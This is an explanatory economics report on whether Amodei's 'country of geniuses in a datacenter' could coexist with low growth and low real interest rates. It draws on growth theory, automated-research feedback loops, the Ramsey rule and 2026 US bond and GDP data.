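# Could a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" exist alongside low growth and low interest rates?

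## The scenario, and what counts as low growth and low interest rates

A "country of geniuses in a datacenter" is a hypothetical stage of artificial intelligence in which AI systems are better than the best human experts at most intellectual work and run in millions of copies at many times human speed. The phrase comes from *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay published in October 2024 by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Many people who build AI expect such systems to multiply economic growth, and standard economics ties fast expected growth to high interest rates. Yet investors make decades-long loans to the US government at rates that look too low for a world about to grow that fast. Perhaps they do not expect such systems soon, or perhaps the systems could arrive and leave growth, interest rates or both roughly unchanged. Economists who write on the subject mostly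 use the broader term transformative AI, meaning AI with a large and lasting effect on living standards or on human survival.

### What Amodei describes

Amodei prefers the label "powerful AI". He has in mind a model, probably similar in form to today's large language models, with these properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics and engineering. It can prove unsolved theorems, write very good novels and build difficult software from scratch.
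- It can use everything a person working remotely can use: text, sound, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet. Through these it can order materials, direct experiments and instruct people, with more skill than the most capable humans.
- It works on its own for hours, days or weeks, and asks for clarification when a smart employee would.
- It has no body, but it can operate existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
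- The computers that trained it can run millions of copies. Each copy takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, unless slow software or the physical world holds it up.
- The copies can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as human colleagues do, with some groups specially trained for particular jobs.

This list describes what the systems can do and how many of them there are. It doesn't include output, wages or prices, so how much growth the systems would bring is a separate question. Amodei expects limits such as slow experiments and legal constraints to hold the systems back at first.

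Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, from January 2026, repeats the definition and adds a number. It asks the reader to imagine being a national security adviser when 50 million people, each far more capable than any Nobel laureate, statesman or technologist, appear somewhere in the world in about 2027. They take ten cognitive actions for every one that other people take. Taken literally, they would do the mental work of 500 million people at human speed, roughly three times the US labour force. But the 50 million figure is only part of a thought experiment, and the definition itself commits Amodei only to "millions".

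Current systems have some of these properties. In January Amodei wrote that some of the strongest engineers he knew were handing almost all their coding to AI, and that models were beginning to make progress on unsolved mathematics. He thought powerful AI might be one to two years away and very probably no more than a few, though he conceded it could take considerably longer. In September the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, agreed that an explosion in capabilities was already happening, citing OpenAI's announcement of a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. None of the three claims that an existing system outdoes the best humans at everything a remote worker does, which is a much wider claim.

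### Growth, as a rate and as a level

In this report, growth means the yearly rise in real GDP per person, which is the inflation-adjusted value of the goods and services an economy produces, divided by its population. Official US releases lead with total GDP, which rises somewhat faster than GDP per person when the population is growing. They also give quarterly changes at an annual rate, which is how much GDP would grow over a full year if the quarter's pace continued.

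On that measure, the latest figure is high. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) puts growth at an annual rate of 4.3%, or about 1.1% in the quarter itself, up from an annual rate of 2.2% in the second quarter. Faster investment and a recovery in government spending account for most of the increase. First-quarter growth was 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026), so the three quarters average a little under 3%. That earlier release put second-quarter growth at 1.5%, since revised to 2.2%, and the first estimate for the third quarter was 3.4%. With revisions this large, one good quarter is weak evidence of a new trend.

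Productivity, or output per hour of work, is the steadier guide to a technology's effect. It rose 2.1% over the year to the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) cites bureau data showing growth of 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019. The extra 0.7 points a year is a real improvement, but the period began before the current generation of AI models existed. The 3.6% in the headline is growth in a single quarter, expressed at an annual rate.

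We can compare this with the growth the geniuses might bring. Moll and Imas advise people to first ask how much richer they expect everyone to be in 15 years, and then work out the growth rate. Growth compounds, so at a yearly rate *g*, income after *T* years is (1 + *g*)^*T* times its starting value. Doubling income in 15 years therefore takes growth of 4.7% a year, and a tenfold rise takes 16.6%.

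| Growth per year | Income after 15 years | Income after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.3 times today's | 1.8 times |
| 4.7% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 4.2 times | 17 times |
| 16.6% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 30% | 51 times | about 2,600 times |

These rates are also averages over the whole period, so a slow start requires faster growth later. If growth stays at 2% for the first five years, doubling on schedule requires 6.1% a year over the remaining ten, and the tenfold rise requires almost 25%.

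Amodei thinks that sustained GDP growth of 10–20% a year may be possible. Some go further, such as the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom Moll and Imas quote on growth of 30% a year or more. Thirty percent is the usual threshold for "explosive" growth of the world economy and is about ten times the historical rate. Moll and Imas's own baseline for the next 10 to 15 years is 4–5%. That is modest only compared with these forecasts, because it would more than double the current rate of about 2% and make people twice as rich in about 15 years. So someone can doubt that growth will reach double digits and still expect AI to have a large effect.

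### Which interest rate

A real interest rate is the interest rate minus expected inflation. A lender who earns 5% and expects prices to rise by 2% expects to gain about 3% in purchasing power. For US government debt, the real rate is visible in the market as the yield on Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS). The principal of these bonds rises with consumer prices, so their yield is what an investor earns on top of inflation. Breakeven inflation is the gap between the TIPS yield and the yield on an ordinary Treasury bond of the same length. It is the average inflation rate at which the two bonds would pay equally well.

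The rate in the news is usually a different one. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, steers an overnight rate, the policy rate, and moves it in response to present inflation and employment. It raised that rate in September 2026 for the first time in three years and then held it in October, with inflation at 3.6% on its preferred measure, according to Daily Sabah's *US economy grows at 3.4% in Q3, beating estimates* (2026). A long-term rate reflects expectations much further ahead. Roughly,

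long-term real rate = average real short-term rate that investors expect over the bond's life + term premium.

The bond manager PIMCO describes the term premium as the compensation investors want for locking in a fixed payment instead of holding short bonds and renewing them. The expected short rates depend on the neutral rate, or r*, which is the real short-term rate that would hold with full employment and stable inflation. Nobody can observe r*, and estimates of it are very uncertain. PIMCO uses the "five-year, five-year forward" as a stand-in. This is the rate that bond prices imply for the five years starting five years from now, when the current business cycle should have faded, though it still includes a term premium.

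Short-term real interest rates are currently close to zero, while long-term ones are almost 3%. *US-Anleihen* (2026), an article from the German investor site Aktiencheck, subtracts September's inflation of 3.7% from the policy rate of 4.00% to get a real policy rate of about 0.3%. On the same day, 19 November, 10-year TIPS yielded 2.88%. Long-term rates are more useful for a question about AI, because growth that begins in 2029 or 2035 has little bearing on what the Federal Reserve does in December but should matter a good deal to anyone lending for 10 or 30 years.

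A second Aktiencheck article, also headed *US-Anleihen* (2026), gives yields for 23 November 2026 of 2.78% on 10-year TIPS and 3.19% on 30-year TIPS. The 5-year yield was 2.58%, so the five-year, five-year forward was about 3.0%. Yields fluctuate from week to week. EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026) reported that the Treasury's own 10-year series rose from 2.63% to 2.92% in ten days that month.

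Even so, the 10-year TIPS yield has risen about one percentage point in twelve months. At the Treasury's auction on 19 November, the yield was 2.903%, the highest at any 10-year TIPS auction since July 2002, according to *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026), also from Aktiencheck. Fear of inflation explains little of this rise. In *Is It Real?*, Chinn (2026) compared ordinary and inflation-protected yields and found that most of the rise in 10-year rates between late February and late September was in real rates. Breakeven inflation was only 2.15% at the November auction. Ordinary 10-year Treasuries yielded about 5.06% on 2 December, almost exactly their level when that auction closed (*Inflationsgeschützte US-Anleihen*, 2026).

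Whether 2.8% counts as low depends on the comparison, since it is high for the past two decades but well below the record of 4.41%, from January 2000.

### The argument in dispute

The reasoning that connects all this to AI is short.

1. A country of geniuses would bring fast growth.
2. When people expect fast growth, real interest rates rise, because those who expect to be richer save less now and firms want to borrow more.
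3. Real interest rates are low.

Therefore investors do not expect a country of geniuses soon.

The conclusion is about what investors expect, and they may be wrong. It also holds only if they expect growth to rise once the geniuses arrive. An investor who thinks the geniuses will arrive in 2027 but be held up for twenty years by permits, power lines and clinical trials can consistently buy a 30-year bond at 3%. In that case, no one could infer from low rates when she expects the geniuses to arrive.

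The third premise was easier to accept a year ago. Yields are now at their highest in more than two decades, so the premise needs rewording to say that real rates are low compared with what they would be if investors expected fast growth. On the cautious assumption that each extra point of expected growth adds only half a point to real rates, long-term yields would rise four points if investors came to expect 10% growth instead of 2%. They have risen about one point in the past year. The reworded premise still holds, but it now depends on the second premise for the size of the effect, and some of the past year's rise could still reflect a small chance of very fast growth.

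Fast or modest growth can occur with high or low real interest rates, so there are four possible outcomes. Most entries below pair one author's view of growth with another's view of rates.

| | High real rates | Low real rates |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast growth** | Amodei on growth; on rates, the central bankers who expect AI to raise the neutral rate | PIMCO, for growth that speeds up but stays far below 10% |
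| **Modest growth** | Moll and Imas on growth; on rates, *US-Anleihen*, which puts high yields down to expected Federal Reserve increases or to a premium for debt and uncertainty | Moll and Imas on growth; PIMCO on rates, if anxious households save more |

PIMCO comes closest to defending a whole cell of the table, that is, a combination of growth and interest rates. It thinks AI may raise growth in the long run but lower real rates over the medium term, because households that fear for their jobs save more and buy safe assets. It reports that a growing share of central bankers expect AI to raise rates. Neither PIMCO nor these central bankers are considering growth of 10–20%, so the top row of the table includes claims about very different amounts of growth. The bottom left cell most closely matches the United States in late 2026.

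People who argue about these outcomes often mean different things by "could". All four are logically possible, since Amodei's definition fixes neither growth nor interest rates. A stricter test is whether a standard model can produce the outcome, and double-digit growth passes it. The economists Moll and Imas don't think a growth explosion will happen soon, but they show that one can occur in an extended version of the Solow model, the textbook account of how capital, labour and technology produce output. Once machines can replace labour in the model, innocuous-looking numbers are enough to produce the explosion.

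The practical dispute is over what is likely within about 15 years. Moll and Imas call growth above 10% in that period extremely unlikely because several assumptions would all have to hold at once, including fast automation across the whole economy and continued spending on the things that AI makes cheap. They make no claim about 2080 or 2100. Amodei regards much faster growth than today's as almost guaranteed, but says only that 10–20% may be possible. These positions conflict less than the headlines suggest, and most of the remaining disagreement is about speed.

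## The case that such AI would bring fast growth

Standard growth theory explains why income per person in rich countries grows at about 2% a year. It also implies that growth would be much faster if firms could manufacture workers. Both results come from a production function, which is a formula for how much an economy can produce from its inputs:

*Y* = *A* × *K*^(1/3) × *L*^(2/3)

*Y* is output, *K* is capital such as machines, buildings and computers, and *L* is labour. *A* is technology, which covers everything that lets the same machines and people produce more. Each exponent is roughly the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1%, so 1% more labour raises output by about two thirds of 1%. Because the exponents add up to one, doubling both capital and labour doubles output. For example, a country that built a copy of every factory and hired a copy of every worker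 would produce twice as much.

Doubling capital alone raises output by only 26%, because there are twice as many machines but no extra workers to run them. The next doubling costs twice as much and again adds 26%. Economists call this diminishing returns to capital. Eventually a country's savings are only enough to replace the machines that wear out, and from then on income per person grows only as fast as technology improves.

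Firms can invest their profits in more machines, such as lorries, but investment can't produce more people. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, call labour "non-accumulable" for this reason. If a computer program, with a robot where necessary, can do a person's job, a firm can add a worker for the price of the hardware. Labour then becomes accumulable, and the diminishing returns to investment disappear because machines and workers can increase together.

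In the simplest version of the argument, machines can do all work and output is proportional to their number. Suppose $100 of machines produce $50 of output a year and people save a fifth of it. They then invest $10 in new machines, so the stock grows by 10%, less whatever wears out. Output and investment grow at the same rate, and this can continue without new inventions. If inventions let each machine build more machines, the growth rate rises. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews the literature and finds that full automation of production would speed up growth dramatically under almost any standard assumptions.

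Land and raw materials would still be in limited supply. Trammell and Korinek allow for this by letting natural resources earn a constant share of income. In the long run,

growth = technology growth ÷ share of income earned by inputs that investment cannot increase.

The share of income going to inputs that can't be accumulated is about two thirds today, nearly all of it wages, so growth of 2% a year implies technological progress of about 1.3% a year. If machines could do all the work and natural resources earned 5% of income, the same rate of progress would produce growth of about 27% a year. If the share were 20%, growth would be a little under 7%. Natural resources currently earn less than 5% of income, with no clear upward trend, but much of the case against fast growth is that other scarce inputs would raise the share.

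### Fifty million extra workers

Amodei imagines 50 million geniuses appearing. Suppose they join the US labour force of about 170 million and can do any job at human speed, while capital and technology stay the same. Labour rises by 29%, and output rises to (220/170)^(2/3) times its old level, a gain of about 19%. If the AI workers are ten times as fast as people, they do the work of 500 million, and output rises to (670/170)^(2/3), or about 2.5, times its old level. Output grows less than labour, which almost quadruples, because all the workers share offices, laboratories and machines meant for 170 million people. If investors later expanded these in proportion, output would reach 3.9 times its old level.

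Both gains are level effects, which raise output once, rather than growth effects, which permanently raise the growth rate. The 2.5-fold gain would produce growth of about 20% a year if spread over five years, or about 6% a year if spread over 15. Growth would then return to its old rate, so fast growth would last only if the number of AI workers, robots or new ideas kept rising. With capital and technology fixed, the human and artificial workforce would have to expand by 15% a year for output to grow by 10% a year.

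The example overstates what the AI workers could do by assuming they can replace people in every job, including nursing and roofing. The systems Amodei describes have no bodies and would need robots for those jobs. But it also understates their abilities by treating a genius as a fast but otherwise ordinary worker.

There may not be enough chips yet either. According to Trammell and Korinek, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million human-speed AI workers if software were as efficient as the brain. The chips' total computing capacity has doubled about every ten months. At that pace, it could run 50 million workers in about two years and the equivalent of 500 million in a little under five, if the chips did nothing else. These figures depend on a rough estimate that the brain performs 10^15 operations a second.

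The level effect could be large even if AI doesn't take over every job. Erdil and Besiroglu consider an economy in which people still do a tenth of all tasks and AI makes the rest practically free. Output rises 100-fold if the abundant tasks can substitute moderately well for the scarce ones. If people do a quarter of tasks and substitution is much poorer, output rises eightfold, which is still about 15% growth a year if spread over 15 years. They consider this argument weaker than their others because it requires practically unlimited AI labour, and because the gains could take so long to arrive that growth is never very fast.

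### What an AI worker would cost

How quickly the AI workforce could keep growing depends on what each AI worker costs. Erdil and Besiroglu model an economy without technological progress, where people invest a constant share of output in ordinary capital and AI workers. In 2023, hardware to match the brain's estimated 10^15 operations a second cost about $15,000. At that price, the model economy grows by 30% a year if it invests about 20% of its output, a normal investment rate in Western countries.

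This calculation leaves out robots. Industrial robot systems, for instance for spot welding, cost around $100,000 each. Putting that price into the same equations, and keeping investment at 20% of output, gives much lower growth:

| Cost of one AI worker | Growth per year, before wear and tear |
|---|---|
| $15,000 (chips only) | 30% |
| $65,000 (half the workers also need a robot) | 11% |
| $115,000 (all of them need a robot) | 7% |
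| $150,000 (chips only, if the brain is ten times as fast as estimated) | 6% |

Wear and tear also makes a large difference. If chips and other machines lost 30% of their value each year, an economy investing 20% of its output in $15,000 AI workers would only replace what it lost. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that investing 40%, as some East Asian countries have done, restores growth of 30%. Cheaper chips would help more. When they wrote, the price of a given amount of computing was halving about every two and a half years. Two halvings would cut the cost of a worker to $3,750 and raise growth before wear and tear from 30% to almost 80%. But a rush to buy AI workers would also push up the price of chips, an effect that is not in the model. The 30% figure is therefore best read as evidence that explosive growth is possible at plausible prices, because it is too sensitive to those prices to serve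 as a forecast.

Doubling a country's population may double its output without making anyone richer. AI workers would raise income per person, because they would add to output without adding to the number of people who consume it. It is less clear whether people could use so much output without new kinds of products. Erdil and Besiroglu agree that explosive growth would be much harder if AI did not speed up research, but they add that giving everyone the living standard of a country's richest residents would multiply its GDP many times over, using existing technology.

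### Research that pays for more research

The argument so far has assumed that technology improves at a steady pace or not at all. But a country of geniuses would also do research, and any number of people can use the same idea at once. A second factory needs its own machines, but nobody has to reinvent the assembly line for it. So if an economy doubles its machines, workers and research, output should more than double, because twice the machines and workers would double output with existing technology, and the extra research would improve that technology.

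Erdil and Besiroglu estimate the size of this bonus with a figure from the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues, who found that technology in the US economy has grown about a third as fast as research effort. With this ratio, called the return to research, at 0.32, doubling research effort eventually makes technology 25% better, so doubling everything multiplies output by 2.5. The larger output then funds a bigger expansion next time, and each doubling of the economy takes less time than the last. Economists call this hyperbolic growth, which on paper reaches infinity at a definite date.

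For growth to run away, two numbers must add up to more than one: the return to research, and the combined exponent, in the production function, of all the inputs that investment can increase. The return to research is about 0.32. At present, investment can increase only capital, which has an exponent of about a third, so the sum is about 0.65 and growth doesn't run away. If investment could also increase labour, the combined exponent would approach one and the sum would be about 1.3. The combined exponent doesn't have to reach one, since it only has to exceed 0.68.

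Some historical evidence supports this case. For most of the past, better technology fed more people, more people had more ideas, and growth sped up over the centuries. Around 1900, richer families were having fewer children, which weakened this feedback loop. AI workers could restore it, because higher output would again lead to more minds and more ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu admit that data on the distant past are unreliable and that some economists give institutions a larger role than population.

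### If ideas get harder to find

The return of one third also supports the serious objection that a great many AI researchers might have less effect than their number suggests. The number of researchers has risen enormously over the past century, yet technology has not improved any faster. Each advance seems to take more work than the last.

The objection has most force if AI automates research while production still needs people. As Trammell and Korinek show, automated research grows with the stock of capital, which grows with technology. This loop sustains itself only if the return to research is at least one, meaning that a 1% increase in research effort improves technology by at least 1%. With a return of one third, each round is weaker than the last. At that return, if the human workforce grew by 1% a year, automating research would in the long run raise technology growth only from 0.33%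 to 0.5% a year.

Even then, growth could be fast for a while. The 10 million AI workers that early-2026 chips could support would match the number of human researchers worldwide. Spending on information-processing equipment is under 2% of US GDP, which leaves room to multiply the number of AI workers before production limits it.

The economy-wide average may also be a poor guide to AI research. The table combines Trammell and Korinek's figures with an estimate for AI algorithms from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026).

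| Field | Growth in technology for each 1% growth in research effort |
|---|---|
| US economy | about 0.3% |
| US economy, adjusted for researchers' ability | about 0.6% |
| AI algorithms | about 1%, possibly more |
| Semiconductors | about 5% |

The second row adjusts for the fall in average ability as more people became researchers. An AI company can avoid this by running many copies of its best model. The returns might also improve because AI systems can get larger as well as more numerous, whereas human researchers are separate brains that exchange information slowly.

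The 5% figure for semiconductors is probably too high, because chip makers also benefit from discoveries in other industries. Scientists may also learn partly from what happens in factories, hospitals and offices, in which case millions of AI geniuses could run short of new information until the rest of the economy caught up.

Some research also has to happen in order, because the design of one experiment depends on the result of the last. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* criticises standard growth models for assuming that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there already are. That assumption becomes implausible when the number of researchers explodes, though the article still concludes that automated research will probably lead to a technological explosion. Even so, a long delay could reduce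 growth over the next 15 years almost as much as a permanent limit would.

### How strong the loop is now

Perhaps AI only has to automate AI research, and the automated researchers will then solve whatever stands in the way of automating everything else. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) starts from this idea. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) works out the conditions under which growth would explode.

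The model has several research sectors that help one another. Better chips, for example, let software researchers run more experiments, and better software helps engineers design chips. These spillovers strengthen the feedback loop. Higher output also strengthens it by paying for more research. Diminishing returns weaken the loop because later ideas are harder to find, and it can also weaken when research has to wait for tasks that AI cannot yet do. Growth becomes explosive if the spillovers and the extra research funding together outweigh the diminishing returns.

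In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI does all software research and 5% of the research in other sectors. The model reaches a singularity within six years, meaning that growth becomes infinite. This is impossible in a real economy, so the result is best read as growth accelerating until something outside the model stops it. Bottlenecks do not change the outcome as long as AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. This answers much of the objection that ideas are getting harder to find, since low returns to research in any one sector need not prevent growth from accelerating. But the simulation assumes full automation of software research, and the six-year figure is not a forecast of when that will happen.

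Cunningham, Halperin and colleagues examine whether the loop can already sustain itself. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as AI progress that speeds up without more human researchers or computing power. They measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

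The calculation has three steps.

1. Doubling research effort eventually doubles the efficiency of AI algorithms, because the return to research in this field is about one.
2. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index.
3. To keep the loop going, those 4.5 points must be enough to double research effort again, which takes a gain of roughly 15% per point.

The actual gain seems to be below the threshold. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive, which works out to 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold increase in productivity. At 9%, each advance leads to another that is a little more than half as large, so the process dies out unless people add more researchers or chips.

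Even 9% is probably too high, because it relies on employees' own impressions and treats a speedup in people's work as a speedup in all of research, when their work is only one part of it. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a survey by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, of technical workers who reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Over the same 16 points, those gains would be only 2–4% per point.

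But an average over more than a year can hide a recent increase, and there are signs of one. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, its Mythos Preview model beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for its 2025 models. The threshold is also too strict, because the calculation leaves out the revenue from better AI, which companies can spend on more chips. The loop looks too weak at present, but the evidence can't establish how long that will last.

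A stronger loop might not raise GDP much at first. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help improve AI itself, from broad abilities, which help the wider economy. AI could keep improving at coding, mathematics and other work that is easy to check while making much less progress on messier jobs. Progress could also come in spurts. If computer code already runs at half its maximum possible speed, research can at most double its speed.

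Better research could still lead fairly directly to fast growth. Machines that can do every production task are possible in principle, and Trammell and Korinek point out that faster research would bring them sooner. Geniuses without bodies could therefore help design the robots that would let the economy accumulate labour the way it accumulates capital. Fast growth doesn't depend on a self-sustaining loop in AI research, since ordinary progress that produced cheap and capable robots would have the same effect on production.

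### Who predicts what

Growth could reach the 10–20% a year that Amodei suggests without faster research. Trammell and Korinek's formula gives growth in that range if technology keeps improving at its present pace and the inputs that investment can't increase earn between 7% and 13% of income. Aschenbrenner's 30% or more would require that share to be below 5%, or technology to improve faster, so his forecast depends much more on automated research.

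Only some researchers who study explosive growth estimate its likelihood. Erdil and Besiroglu think that, if AI can do nearly all the work people do, growth of at least 30% a year by the end of the century is about as likely as not. They consider a probability below 20% unreasonably low, but warn that their models describe conditions nobody has observed. They report that Tom Davidson put the chance at 30% in 2021, also assuming sufficiently advanced AI arrives. The economist Robin Hanson calculated in 2001 that machine intelligence could raise annual growth from about 4% to around 40%.

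The two probabilities cover a much longer period than Moll and Imas's claim that growth above 10% is extremely unlikely within about 15 years, so someone could accept both the probabilities and the claim. Slow growth in the early years would not rule out fast growth later. Erdil and Besiroglu show that if AI takes over the same number of tasks each year, most of the growth comes near the end, when it takes over the last tasks holding back the rest. They consider 30 to 40 years the longest plausible gap between AI's first clear effect on growth and full automation.

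## Why fast growth would be expected to raise real interest rates

Low bond yields are evidence about AI only if investors who expected fast growth would refuse to lend at those yields. In a January 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that such investors would refuse. Their argument is mainly about saving, but firms' borrowing matters too.

### Saving when you expect to be richer

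An extra $100 matters less to someone who spends $100,000 a year than to someone who spends $30,000. For someone who expects their income to triple, saving means moving money from a time when they are poorer to a time when they are richer, so they will only save if the return is good. This preference for spreading spending evenly over time is called consumption smoothing.

Economists usually assume that the value of an extra dollar is proportional to *C*^(−γ), where *C* is consumption and γ measures how much people dislike uneven consumption. Doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar if γ is 1 and cuts it to a quarter if γ is 2.

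Suppose someone lends a dollar for a year at the real interest rate *r*. She gets back 1 + *r* dollars, but her consumption has meanwhile grown at the rate *g*, so each of those dollars is worth only (1 + *g*)^(−γ) times as much to her as a dollar today. She is also impatient, and discounts next year by a further 1 + ρ. The loan leaves her exactly as well off as before if

1 + *r* = (1 + ρ) × (1 + *g*)^γ.

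At a higher rate everybody would want to lend, and at a lower rate everybody would want to borrow. Every loan needs both a lender and a borrower, so the market settles at the rate in between. For small numbers the equation is approximately

*r* = ρ + γ*g*,

which economists call the Ramsey rule. With impatience of 1% a year, it gives these real interest rates:

| Expected growth | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
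|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| 10% | 6% | 11% | 21% |
| 30% | 16% | 31% | 61% |

The rule predicts the direction of the effect much more clearly than its size. Economists usually set γ between 0.5 and 5, according to the paper that grew out of the post, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023). One estimate based on the behaviour of mortgage borrowers implies a γ of 10. If people were sure of 10% growth, even the lowest of these values would put real rates at 6%, twice the current long-term yield.

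A risk of extinction also discourages saving, because nobody may be left to spend the money. If δ is the yearly probability of extinction, the rule becomes

*r* = ρ + γ*g* + δ,

so a 1% yearly risk adds about one percentage point. In an extreme example from Chow and colleagues, people think there is a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct next year. Someone who borrows $10 at no interest then expects to repay only $5 on average, and would go on borrowing until the interest rate reached 100%.

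High bond yields could mean that investors expect AI to make everyone rich, or that they expect it to kill everyone. Andrews and Farboodi (2025) point out in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* that unlimited abundance would affect bonds in the same way as extinction, since nobody would need the money in either case.

Nobody has good data on how fear of extinction affects interest rates. But Chow and colleagues review studies of individuals that support the idea that people save less when they expect to die sooner. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which reduces life expectancy to about 60, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

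### Firms that want to borrow

A firm will borrow at 8% to buy a machine if it expects the machine to earn more than 8% after wear and tear. Anything that makes machines more profitable therefore raises the rate firms are willing to pay. AI workers would have this effect because equipment earns more when there are more workers to use it, as a laboratory does when it has more scientists.

Suppose a country's capital is worth three years of output, earns a third of all income and loses 6% of its value each year to wear and tear. Each $100 of capital then earns about $11 a year, or $5 after wear and tear. If the 50 million geniuses from Amodei's thought experiment joined the workforce at ten times human speed, output with the same machines would rise about 2.5-fold, and each $100 of capital would earn about $28, or $22 after wear and tear. Firms would compete for loans at rates far above today's,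 and savers who could buy a share of those machines would be reluctant to hold a bond at 3%. Because bonds are safer, their yield wouldn't have to rise all the way to 22%.

The extra profit would attract investment, and each new machine would lower the return on the next. In the standard model, this continues until the return falls to the rate that savers require, ρ + γ*g*. Firms' demand for capital can push rates up quickly, but households' willingness to save determines where they settle. If machines could do all the work, however, investing in them would also add labor, and the return might not fall much.

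The last productivity boom gives this route some support. Klein, who writes the economics newsletter The Overshoot, points out that US real interest rates rose during the 1990s. The record 10-year TIPS yield dates from near the end of that boom. Andrews and Farboodi, who find that yields have tended to fall around the release of major AI models, mention a possible complication. Good news about future technology can lead firms to delay investments that are risky and hard to undo, which temporarily reduces borrowing.

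### How a chance of fast growth changes a yield

The simple Ramsey rule assumes that everyone knows what growth will be. Real investors have to weigh several possible futures, and a modest chance of very fast growth affects long-term yields less than one might think.

Take a bond that pays $100, adjusted for inflation, in 30 years. Let γ be 1 and impatience be 1%. If growth is certain to be 2%, the bond is worth about $41 today, a yield of 3.0%. If growth is certain to be 10%, people will be 17 times richer when the bond pays out, and the bond is worth only about $4 today.

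Suppose investors see a 20% chance that 10% growth starts now and an 80% chance of 2% growth. The bond is then worth 80% of $41 plus 20% of $4, or about $33.60, which corresponds to a yield of about 3.7%. That is lower than the probability-weighted average of the two interest rates, 4.6%, because the yield comes from averaging prices. Nearly all of the bond's value comes from the slow-growth case, in which investors still value the $100 highly.

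| Chance that 10% growth starts now | 10-year real yield | 30-year real yield |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| 20% | 4.2% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 6.2% | 5.1% |
| 80% | 8.9% | 7.4% |
| 100% | 11% | 11% |

Raising the growth rate in the fast future makes little difference to the 30-year yield. Even if the bond were worth nothing in that future, a 20% chance of it would lift the yield only to 3.8%. A larger γ also makes little difference. With γ at 2, a 20% chance of 10% growth adds about 0.8 points to the yield instead of 0.7. A long-term yield is therefore a better guide to how likely investors think an AI boom is than to how large they think it would be.

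The boom's start date matters more for shorter bonds. With a 20% chance of a boom that starts in ten years, the 30-year yield still rises to 3.6%, but the 10-year yield stays at 3.0% because the bond matures before the boom raises incomes.

### What Chow, Halperin and Mazlish conclude

Chow and colleagues did a more elaborate version of this calculation. They assumed that growth is normally 1.8% a year and that each year brings some chance of transformative AI. If it arrives, there is an 85% chance that growth jumps to 30% a year and a 15% chance that humanity dies out. They took the yearly chances from forecasts by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, which start at 2% and rise to 4%. They set γ at 1 and impatience at 1%.

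Without transformative AI, the model gives a 30-year real yield of 2.8%. Cotra's forecasts raise it to 5.9%. Other forecasts have these effects:

| Belief about when transformative AI arrives | Rise in the 30-year real yield, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 10% chance by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20% chance by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% chance by 2043 (Cotra) | about 3 |
| 50% chance by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% chance by 2027 | 13.0 |

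The yearly chance of transformative AI affects bond yields almost exactly as a yearly risk of extinction would, because a bond is worth almost nothing to someone who is either extremely rich or dead. A 50% chance within five years is about 13% a year, which raises the yield by 13 percentage points. For the same reason, the predicted yield barely depends on how dangerous investors think the technology is. Changing the probability that AI causes extinction from 0% to 100% raises the yield only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

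At the end of 2022 the actual 30-year yield was 1.6%. Chow and colleagues offered two explanations for the gap. Either investors were right that transformative AI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years, or they were badly wrong, and people who knew better could make a great deal of money. Chow and colleagues preferred the first because financial markets are usually good at gathering information. They also thought the market was "decisively rejecting" the arrival of transformative AI within ten years.

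Even without AI, the model gave a yield of 2.8%, when the actual yield was 1.6%, so Chow and colleagues relied on how much the model predicted AI would raise the yield. With Cotra's forecasts, the predicted rise was about three percentage points. The actual yield has since risen about half as much, by 1.6 points between the end of 2022 and November 2026, when it was 3.19%. If AI were the only cause, a rise of this size would imply a chance of transformative AI within 20 years of between 20% and 45%. But it would be wrong to assume that AI was the only cause, because the 30-year yield had already risen by two points during 2022, which Chow and colleagues attributed mostly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy.

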